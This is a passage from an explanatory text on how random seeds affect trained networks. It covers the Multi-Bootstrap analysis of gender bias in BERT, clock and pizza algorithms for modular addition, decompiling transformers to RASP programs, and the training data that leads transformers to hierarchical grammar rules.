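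Because the two ranges overlap, comparing a single pair of networks can mislead. Suppose a researcher had only one treated network, the one that scored about 0.4, and compared it with an untreated network from another seed. If the untreated network were seed 1, which scored 0.571, the treatment would seem to lower the score by about 0.17, close to the true average effect. If it were seed 0, which scored 0.368, the treatment would seem to raise the score slightly. Pairs from the ends of the two ranges could mislead even more. An untreated network at 0.1 and a treated one at 0.4 would suggest that swapping words makes bias much worse, and an untreated network at 0.7 and a treated one at 0.0 would suggest that it removes bias altogether.

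Extreme pairs are rare, but it would not be unusual for a comparison of one treated and one untreated network to suggest the wrong direction for the effect. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped and the treated networks have a standard deviation between 0.07 and 0.11, a randomly chosen treated network will score higher than a randomly chosen untreated one between 11 and 15 per cent of the time. This happens even though the treatment works and its effect is about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds.

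The treated networks had both swapped text and 50,000 more steps of training, and either could have changed the score. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate* found that bias scores keep changing with further training even after the loss has levelled off. If those changes are random, they should mostly cancel over 25 networks and are unlikely to produce an average fall of 0.162, but a steady downward drift could. A third set of networks, trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, would have separated the effect of the swapped text from that of the extra training.

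### The Multi-Bootstrap

The average difference of −0.162 depends on which 25 seeds the researchers happened to use and on which 60 occupations happened to be in the test. The second source of error is easy to underrate. For a single network with a correlation of 0.423, the usual approximation for the standard error due to having only 60 occupations is

(1 − 0.423²)/√60 ≈ 0.11,

about as large as the spread between seeds. More seeds would not remove it, because every network faces the same 60 occupations.

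Sellam and colleagues account for both with a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if researchers collected new data, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data they already have. The quantity of interest is *θ*, the expected score over all possible seeds. With *n* seeds, the estimate is the average

*θ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *L̂*(*S*ⱼ),

where *L̂*(*S*ⱼ) is the score of the network from seed *S*ⱼ on the available test. The effect of a treatment, *δ*, is *θ* for the treated networks minus *θ* for the untreated ones. The procedure goes as follows.

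1. Put each condition's results in a table, with one row per test example and one column per pretraining seed.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear several times and others not at all.
3. Separately, draw as many rows as the table has in the same way.
4. Using only the drawn rows, compute the score for each drawn column. Average over the columns, and subtract one condition's average from the other's.
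5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Sellam and colleagues did so 1,000 times.

The middle 95 per cent of the resulting differences gives a 95 per cent interval for *δ*. The p-value here is the share of draws in which the treated networks were no less biased, so a p-value of 0.001 means one draw in the thousand. For the bias score, the rows are occupations, and the correlation must be recalculated for each draw. A typical draw contains about 16 of the 25 seeds and 38 of the 60 occupations, some of them more than once.

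The five classifiers on each pretrained network share that network's peculiarities, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence about pretraining. The Multi-Bootstrap draws only pretraining seeds and averages over all the classifiers for each seed it draws. Counting the 125 untreated scores as independent runs would give their average a standard error of about 0.010. With 25 independent averages and a standard deviation of 0.11, the correct figure is 0.11/√25, or 0.022, before allowing for the limited number of occupations. The procedure also works with only one fine-tuning run per network.

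### Three ways to set up a comparison

In a paired design, such as the experiment with continued training, each treated network starts from an untreated one. The Multi-Bootstrap then uses the same drawn seeds and examples for both conditions. If seed 1 is unusually biased, it raises both averages whenever it is drawn, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

In a second example, Sellam and colleagues used saved checkpoints from five of their pretraining runs to test whether two million steps of pretraining give better networks than one million. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 83.7 to 84.4 per cent. The bootstrap distributions of the two averages overlapped heavily, but the two-million-step average was higher in nearly every draw, and the p-value was below 0.001. On RTE, another inference task, accuracy rose more, from 64.4 to 65.5 per cent, but the p-value was 0.141.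 The benefit of pairing depends on how closely the members of a pair resemble each other. A later section calculates this benefit and covers the problems with bootstrapping from as few as five seeds.

In an unpaired design, each condition has several networks, but there is no natural way to match them across conditions, for instance because the architectures differ. The Multi-Bootstrap then draws seeds separately for each condition but still uses the same test examples for both. This assumes that the seeds' effects in one condition are unrelated to those in the other. If they were positively related, the method would overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

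In a fixed-baseline design, the researcher compares many networks with a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of a published model, so only the networks contribute variation between seeds. Sellam and colleagues compared their 25 networks with the published BERT in this way on SQuAD 2.0 and found that theirs did better by between 1.9 and 2.9 points, with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that their training procedure does better, on average, than one network produced by the original procedure, although they present it as a test of whether their procedure outperforms the original procedure itself. They say elsewhere in the paper that researchers with only one baseline network can't make claims about the baseline's variance.

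### Retraining from the beginning

Continued training only adds swapped text at the end. Sellam and colleagues also asked whether it would help to use it throughout, and pretrained another 25 BERTs from scratch on the augmented data for two million steps each. These had no counterparts among the earlier networks, so the comparison was unpaired. The fully retrained networks had an average bias score of 0.192, against 0.256 for those with continued training. (The paired analysis gives 0.261 for the same networks, probably because each analysis averages over its own random draws.)

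Sellam and colleagues then repeated the test twice, once drawing new seeds while keeping all 60 occupations and once drawing new occupations while keeping all the networks.

| What the bootstrap draws again | Difference in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The difference hardly changes, but the p-value falls from 0.132 to 0.005 when the occupations stay fixed. To see why, it helps to write the variance of the estimated difference as approximately

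*σ*²ₛ/*n*ₛ + *σ*²ₓ/*n*ₓ,

where *n*ₛ is the number of seeds per condition, *n*ₓ is the number of occupations, and the two *σ*² terms describe how much the difference varies with each. Drawing only seeds leaves out the second term, and drawing only occupations leaves out the first. Either way the result looks more certain than it is.

If the bootstrap differences are roughly bell-shaped, the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.027 from seeds alone, 0.041 from occupations alone, and 0.057 from both. The occupations were therefore the larger source of uncertainty in this comparison. Another 25 pretraining runs per condition would have reduced that uncertainty less than a longer list of occupations, and would have taken far more compute.

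The two smaller p-values apply to narrower questions. The value of 0.005 suggests that new sets of networks would probably show the same difference on these same 60 occupations, which is enough for someone who cares only about those occupations. The value of 0.053 concerns how these particular 50 networks would compare on other occupations, so it provides little evidence about the training procedures. A claim that full retraining reduces occupational gender bias more than continued training does has to hold for both new networks and new occupations, and the evidence for that is weak.

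The result also doesn't show that full retraining has no advantage. A standard error of 0.057 gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.18 to +0.05, so the advantage could be as large as the whole effect of continued training. The fully retrained networks also differed from the original MultiBERTs in predicting 20 hidden words per sequence during training rather than 80. Since continued training needs one fortieth as many steps once a pretrained network exists, most people would want stronger evidence before choosing full retraining.

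### What the method assumes

Sellam and colleagues prove that the bootstrap distribution approaches the true distribution of the error as the numbers of seeds and examples grow in a fixed proportion. The proof requires independently drawn seeds, test examples drawn independently from some population, and scores with finite variance. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how many seeds are enough.

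*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) described drawing rows and columns separately, for tables of data in general, before the name Multi-Bootstrap existed. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the statistician McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for data of this kind, and that drawing rows and columns separately slightly overestimates the variance. This overestimate may partly explain why the standard error of 0.057 is larger than the 0.050 that the two sources would produce together, though p-values from 1,000 draws are too coarse to be sure.

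The theorem of Sellam and colleagues also covers scores that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy. A correlation is not such an average, but they state that the method extends to any score that behaves like an average in large samples. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) supports this by proving that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples for a broad class of smooth statistics.

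The assumption about test examples is harder to defend, because Rudinger and colleagues didn't choose Winogender's 60 occupations at random. They took 57 from the researchers behind an earlier study of bias and added "doctor", "firefighter" and "secretary". To estimate the uncertainty in accuracy, Sellam and colleagues drew from all 720 sentences as if they were independent. The twelve sentences about each occupation are nearly identical, so this probably makes the uncertainty look too small.

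Resampling the occupations also cannot show what would have happened with different sentences about the same occupations. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) rebuilt Winogender in several ways and measured how various models' bias scores changed. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original Winogender for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent, when models perform worse on some forms than others. The fall from 0.423 to 0.261 is well supported for BERT-Base and this set of sentences. More seeds or bootstrap draws could not establish whether the same networks would show a similar fall on a differently written test.

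## Clock and pizza: how networks learn modular addition

The BERTs in the previous sections gave different answers when trained with different seeds. Networks can also give all the same answers but compute them in different ways. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what algorithm it has learned. If another seed would have led to a different algorithm, a description of one network is a finding about that network, not about the training procedure.

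Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 13 is 1 more than 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Most of the networks in this section add modulo 59, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and 59 possible answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and found that these networks solved modular addition with an algorithm now known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues then found that very similar networks often use a different algorithm, which they named the pizza.

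### Numbers on a circle

The network receives *a* and *b* as symbols, with no indication of their size or order. During training, it learns an embedding for each symbol, a list of numbers (typically 128) that represents it. To answer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer *c* and outputs the one with the highest score.

After training, the embeddings often form circles. In a suitable pair of dimensions, the number *t* lies at the point

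*E*ₜ = (cos(*wt*), sin(*wt*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

Here *p* is the modulus, and the frequency *k* is a whole number that depends on the training run. When *k* is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, as on a clock face. When *k* is 17 and *p* is 59, each number lies 17 places further round the circle than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

**The clock** adds the two angles *wa* and *wb*. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using two identities from trigonometry:

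cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

These are the coordinates of the point for the sum. The network compares that point with the point for each possible answer by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives the logit

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

It equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is lower for any other *c*. The difficult step is multiplying a number that comes from *a* by a number that comes from *b*. Transformers can do this with attention, which combines the inputs using weights that depend on the inputs.

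**The pizza** starts by averaging the two embeddings, which requires only addition. The result is the midpoint of the straight line between *a* and *b*:

(*E*ₐ + *E*_b)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite if the first cosine is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle the network needs in both cases, because directions 180° apart become 360° apart, which is the same direction.

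To double an angle without multiplying, the network can use the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*, which is never wrong by more than 0.17. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, it gives

|cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)|/2 − |sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)|/2 ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

The same calculation with both inputs turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each possible answer, as in the clock, produces the logit

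|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

These networks can easily compute absolute values because their hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Trained networks use a more elaborate version of the approximation. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 hidden units for a single circle.

### Where the pizza fails

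The pizza's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, a factor that shrinks as *a* and *b* move apart on the circle. The table gives an example for an ordinary clock face, with *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, so each hour is 30°. "Runner-up" is the highest logit of any wrong answer.

| Question | Angle between *a* and *b* | Clock: right answer | Clock: runner-up | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: runner-up |
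|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 150° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 3 + 9 = 0 | 180° | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 3 and 9 are antipodal (at opposite ends of a diameter), so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the pizza gives all twelve answers a logit of zero. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same midpoint but different sums, 8 and 10, so no later step could recover the right answer from this circle. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly antipodal pairs, but for the pairs closest to antipodal, the pizza's logits are only 2.7 per cent of the clock's.

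Using several circles reduces the problem, because a pair that is nearly antipodal at one frequency usually isn't at another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly, and it failed completely at certain distances between *a* and *b*. A clock network with only one circle left was equally accurate at every distance.

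The pizza network also had "accompanying pizzas", circles with twice the frequency of the main ones. Doubling the frequency moves numbers on opposite sides of a circle to the same point. In the clock-face example, 3 and 9 both move to 180°, and reversing the direction of their midpoint gives 0°, the right answer. These extra circles seem to matter mostly early in training. Deleting them from the finished network only reduced its accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent.

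### Telling the two apart

The two main networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* are one-layer transformers. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A's attention weights are constant, so it can add the embeddings but cannot use attention to multiply them. Both models answer every question correctly. When all but one circle was removed, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

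To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. Each response is a list of numbers called a gradient, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of *a*, *b* and *c*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical and the score is 1. Model A scored 0.994 and Model B 0.334.

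*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logits of correct answers. The researchers compute the standard deviation of those logits among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A perfect pizza scores 0 because the difference determines the logit. A high score means that the difference explains little of the variation in the logits. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

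Model B is not a perfect clock. For the clock formula, the angle between the two gradients is *w*(*a* − *b*), and its cosine averages to zero over all pairs, well below Model B's score of 0.334. The boundary between the two classes is also partly a matter of choice. The paper describes pizzas as typically scoring below 0.4 on distance irrelevance, but it uses a cutoff of 0.6 in its statistical analysis.

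Classification can even depend on when training stops. In a network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually dissolved.

### What varied between the runs

To study what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate, *α*, that mixes the two kinds of attention. At *α* = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at *α* = 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. They trained many one-layer networks, drawing *α* at random between 0 and 1 for each. They fixed the width (the length of the embeddings) at 128 in one set of runs and drew it at random between 32 and 512 in another. Every training step used the whole training set, so the order of the data had no effect.

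Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock. The researchers suggest that extra width adds little to attention but gives the rest of the network more capacity.

This result covers a minority of the networks. By the paper's strict standard, 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or more complicated curves, and the main plots exclude them.

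The paper's abstract attributes the choice of algorithm to small changes in "hyperparameters and initializations". Its evidence is good for hyperparameters but weak for initial weights. In the main experiments, each run had its own attention rate as well as its own initial weights, so no runs differ only in the seed. One appendix describes a network with a width of 1,024 and full attention that learned the pizza algorithm "after several tries". The earlier tries presumably ended differently, but the paper doesn't report their number or outcomes. Another appendix covers simpler networks without attention, trained repeatedly with fixed settings. When these networks received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, some runs had circular embeddings and others did not, but the paper doesn't report how many of each.

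Random hyperparameters are a good way to map where each algorithm occurs, but a poor way to measure the effect of the seed. Suppose that half of all runs become clocks. It could be that every run with an attention rate above 0.5 does so and no run below it does, in which case the seed never matters. It could also be that every attention rate produces clocks half the time, in which case attention never matters. The overall share is the same. Let *π*(*α*) be the success probability at rate *α*, here the share of seeds that give a clock, and let *q* be its average over all the rates. Then

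*q*(1 − *q*) = variance of *π*(*α*) + average of *π*(*α*)(1 − *π*(*α*)).

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. On the right, the variance of *π*(*α*) is the part due to attention, and the remaining term is the part due to the seed. The overall share determines the total but not how it divides between these two parts. The share also depends on how the researchers drew the rates. If they had drawn them only between 0 and 0.2, they would have found far fewer clocks. The figure of 34.31 per cent is also an average over a range of conditions, not the success probability under any one of them.

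Plotting each run's outcome against its attention rate gives more information, and the clear transition in the paper's plots shows that attention matters a lot. Runs with similar rates can also stand in for repeated runs if the success probability changes slowly with the rate. This assumption is weakest near the transition, where the seed probably matters most. Two runs at each rate would have avoided the problem, because only the seed could explain why their outcomes differed.

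### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an ancient result about remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees a single solution whenever the divisors have no common factor and their product is the modulus, as with 7 × 13 = 91.

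Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split up this way. But each circle still narrows down the answer by giving high logits to a group of numbers that lie close together at its frequency. Different frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in Model A, and combining their circles greatly widens the gap between the right answer and the runner-up. When *a* = *b*, the clock and pizza formulas are equal. If each circle also has the same weight, the right answer has a logit of 1 and the runner-up 0.994 with one circle, compared with 3 and 1.94 with all three.

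McCracken and colleagues calculate, with some approximations, that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. With ln *n* random frequencies (about four for a modulus of 59), there is at least an even chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 15 per cent of its own value. Networks with trainable embeddings learned roughly this many frequencies.

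To test the theory, the researchers replaced the activity of hidden units with fitted sine waves. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still answered every question correctly after the replacement.

This description is general, but it still excludes some networks. It does not fit networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59) instead of a handful. It also would not fit a network that only memorised the answers.

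McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the embeddings that don't look circular. Researchers usually plot an embedding's principal components, the directions in which it varies most, two at a time. If the two components belong to circles with different frequencies, the plot shows a complicated curve even though each circle is intact. This probably explains many of the strange shapes. It doesn't explain why only 34.31 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed their test for circular embeddings. They tested each component separately for a single frequency, so a network with intact circles would pass however the components were paired.

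### Hundreds of runs per architecture

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock hardly occurs in practice. Their argument concerns the input to the hidden units that follow attention. Earlier work had found that nearly all of these inputs have the form

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*),

where the phases *φ* and *ψ* shift the two waves and vary from unit to unit. When the phases are equal, this expands to

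(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) cos *φ* − (sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) sin *φ*.

The brackets contain twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the hidden units receive the input that the pizza method uses. When the phases differ, the units receive *a* and *b* separately, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In either case, the inputs are sums, so they cannot contain the clock's cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which requires a product.

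The phases therefore show which kind of representation a network has. A unit with equal phases responds most strongly when *a* = *b*, so the researchers recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that each unit responded to most. They did this for four architectures: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two simpler networks that either add the embeddings or place them side by side. The appendix specifies 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 in all, though the main text could be read as giving 703 in total.

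This design has many runs of each condition, unlike the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues. The researchers compared two architectures by computing the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. They repeated the comparison using the centre of each unit's responses instead of its strongest response.

| Architectures | Strongest response | Centre of responses |
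|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

These figures come from the appendix, while a caption in the main text gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the two kinds of attention. In both sets of figures, the networks with the two kinds of attention are far closer to each other than either is to the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

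The small differences between constant and ordinary attention are nevertheless statistically significant, with p-values of less than 0.0001 and 0.0084. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues drew 20,000 points from each distribution, and with samples that large, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. With a hundred points, the same differences might well not have been significant. The comparison with the other rows of the table is more useful here than the p-value.

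The p-values are also probably too small, because the test treats hidden units as independent. Like classifiers trained on the same MultiBERT, units in the same network are not independent.

The most direct evidence against the clock comes from the original networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model A and Model B, which had been the standard example of a clock, and examined the hidden units belonging to one frequency in each. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected of a pizza.

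In a separate test with 100 seeds per architecture and depth, the researchers used topology to classify the shapes of the networks' internal representations by their holes. The first hidden layer's representation was usually a disc in networks with either kind of attention and a torus in networks with side-by-side embeddings.

### Where the two kinds of attention still differ

The kind of attention does appear to make some difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied the measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* to their own networks. On distance irrelevance, the discrepancy between the two kinds of attention was 0.21, compared with 1.25 between the simpler networks. On gradient symmetricity, it was 0.78, compared with 1.35. They label 0.78 a very strong difference in their table, but conclude in the text that the two kinds of attention are very close under all metrics.

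These results are compatible if the networks differ mainly in parts that the phases don't describe. The phases describe the input to the hidden units, whereas gradient symmetricity depends on everything between the embeddings and the logits. In networks with ordinary attention, the researchers also found a few hidden units whose input included the clock's term in *a* + *b*. So attention does some multiplication, but not enough to turn the whole representation into a clock.

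The comparison is also weak as a retraining contrast because the learning rate was three times as high for ordinary attention as for constant attention, and the weight decay was 25 times as high. The small discrepancy therefore reflects several changes, which could have partly cancelled out. Both sets of networks also trained on batches of 59 questions, while Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. That these networks produced no clocks does not establish that the original recipe never does, although the disc in Model B suggests that clocks are at least rarer than the original paper implied.

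The new networks help with the question Zhong and colleagues left open. Those with ordinary attention all had the same training settings, yet their scores on gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance varied widely, spanning much of the gap between the scores of the two simpler architectures. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a network's scores depended on which frequencies it had learned and how far its phases had moved apart. So changing only the seed can change a network's scores considerably, and one network's scores are weak evidence about its architecture.

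### What counts as the same algorithm

The two sides disagree more about how to count algorithms than about what the networks do. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. A programmer could reasonably call these one algorithm or two. Whether different seeds lead to different algorithms depends on how they are counted, as the table shows for modular addition.

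| Two networks count as the same if they have | How much runs differ |
|---|---|
| The same answers | Not at all among the runs that researchers kept, which all answered correctly |
| The same general method of combining frequencies | Very little, if they have trainable embeddings |
| The same shape in the first hidden layer | Usually little within an architecture |
| Similar scores on the clock and pizza measures | Widely, with ordinary attention |
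| The same set of frequencies | Almost always |

The last row follows from an experiment in which McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 seeds and found that every frequency was about equally common. With a modulus of 59, there are 23,751 ways to choose four frequencies out of 29. If each choice were equally likely, two networks with four frequencies each would almost never have the same four. Some combinations are less likely because networks tend to avoid frequencies that are simple multiples of one another, but a great many combinations remain.

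Which of these levels is right depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to edit the circle with frequency 17 needs to know that most other networks won't have it. The choice of frequencies is irrelevant to whether networks of this kind memorise the answers or calculate them. A retraining contrast has to compare conditions at the same level as it compares seeds. If a researcher changes the attention and reports that the network has learned new frequencies, this doesn't show that the change caused them, because a new seed would have done the same.

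### Ten networks per task, written out as programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) counted algorithms at two of these levels in the same networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they convert small transformers into readable programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose basic operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions in a text and combining what they contain.

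Their method first replaces layer normalisation, one of the network's non-linear steps, with a linear approximation, then rewrites the network as an equivalent program. The program can be very long, with more than 16 million lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. They then delete every part that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining numerical tables with simple named operations. In this example, the program shrank to three lines, which count the symbols and choose the most frequent. The researchers accept a program if its output matches the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

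For each of eight tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture and hyperparameters but different seeds. They counted the distinct programs and the distinct computation graphs that remained after the deletions. A computation graph specifies which parts of the network perform the task.

| Task | Networks decompiled, out of 10 | Distinct graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
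| Find the most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Find the more common of two bits | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy a string with no repeated pair of symbols | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbol | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy such a string backwards | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The ten networks that find the most frequent symbol have seven different graphs among them but share one program. A program describes an operation without specifying which layer or attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel) performs it, so two networks that count symbols in different heads have different graphs but the same program. How much the seed appears to matter for this task therefore depends on whether one compares graphs or programs.

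The program is sometimes a finer description than the graph. The ten sorting networks share one graph but have two programs, because identical connections can carry different operations. For the three copying tasks, the seed changed the program as well. The seven decompiled networks that copy strings with no repeated pair had four different programs among them.

The counts probably understate the variety because they leave out the 24 networks that the researchers could not decompile, which may work in less orderly ways. In the counting task, only one of the ten networks yielded a program, so finding a single program there is not evidence that seeds agree. That network was also the only one that still worked well on strings two to three times as long as those in training. The BERTs showed a similar difference in behaviour on HANS.

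Even when ten seeds all lead to the same program, a sizeable share of other seeds could lead to a different one. If 26 per cent of seeds did, ten runs would still all miss it about 5 per cent of the time. The acceptance threshold also allows a program to differ from its network on up to a tenth of inputs, so two networks with the same program may behave differently. These are small networks, each trained on one task. A later section discusses whether internal structure recurs as reliably in language models.

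## Which training sentences lead networks to a grammatical rule

English speakers can turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, so it depends on how the words group into clauses. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

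| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Linear | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

A network trained only on questions like the one about the dogs could learn either rule without making a mistake in training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied which other training sentences lead a transformer to the hierarchical rule. They published a revised version as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025). They ran a retraining contrast with 50 seeds per condition, enough to show how often each kind of training data produces the rule.

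### Earlier experiments with many seeds

The task comes from a debate in linguistics. Chomsky argued that children learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear sentences that rule out the linear one, and concluded that the preference for hierarchy is innate. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether networks without such a built-in preference could learn the rule. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on two small artificial versions of English. They used six architectures and trained 100 seeds for each combination of architecture and language, for a total of 1,200 networks.

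Accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules often varied widely between seeds. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was nearly perfect. Networks were trained on one of two versions of English. In one, auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("does" or "do"), and in the other they did not ("can" or "will"). All six architectures were more likely to move the main auxiliary when trained on the version with agreement, which is a further clue to sentence structure.

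McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, reported medians over 100 seeds for each architecture. A simple recurrent network with one kind of attention had a median accuracy of 64 per cent, but individual seeds ranged from 17 to 90 per cent.

An early study, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), concluded that transformers generalize by word order rather than grammatical structure. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) attributes that result to the training objective. The earlier transformers were trained to produce only the question, whereas language models are trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question. With the language-modelling objective, five seeds averaged about 75 per cent accuracy, and some reached 100. Qin and colleagues kept this objective and changed the data.

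### Fifty seeds with and without centre embedding

In a centre-embedded sentence, one clause sits inside another. For example, "who doesn't sing" comes between the unicorn and its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs, the extra clause comes at the end. The training questions cannot be formed from centre-embedded statements, because the correct answer would reveal the hierarchical rule. Training can still include such statements in a second task, in which the network repeats a statement unchanged. A marker after each statement indicates whether to repeat it or turn it into a question.

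Qin and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the sentences that the models learned to copy. They trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, using the same 50 seeds in each condition.

| Sentences for copying | In-distribution accuracy | Runs that learned the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% in every run | 0 of 50 |
| Right-branching only | 100% in every run | 0 of 50 |
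| Centre-embedded only | 100% in every run | Most |

The exceptions in the last row do not seem to result from stopping training too early. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 seeds for 600,000 steps, and some still learned the linear rule when every sentence for copying was centre-embedded.

No successes in 50 runs does not mean that the success probability is zero. If the probability is *π* and the runs are independent, all 50 will fail with probability (1 − *π*)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *π* at which this would happen 5 per cent of the time:

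(1 − *π*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The data therefore rule out success probabilities above about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For more than about 30 runs, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is much weaker with fewer runs.

| Runs, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success probability |
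|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

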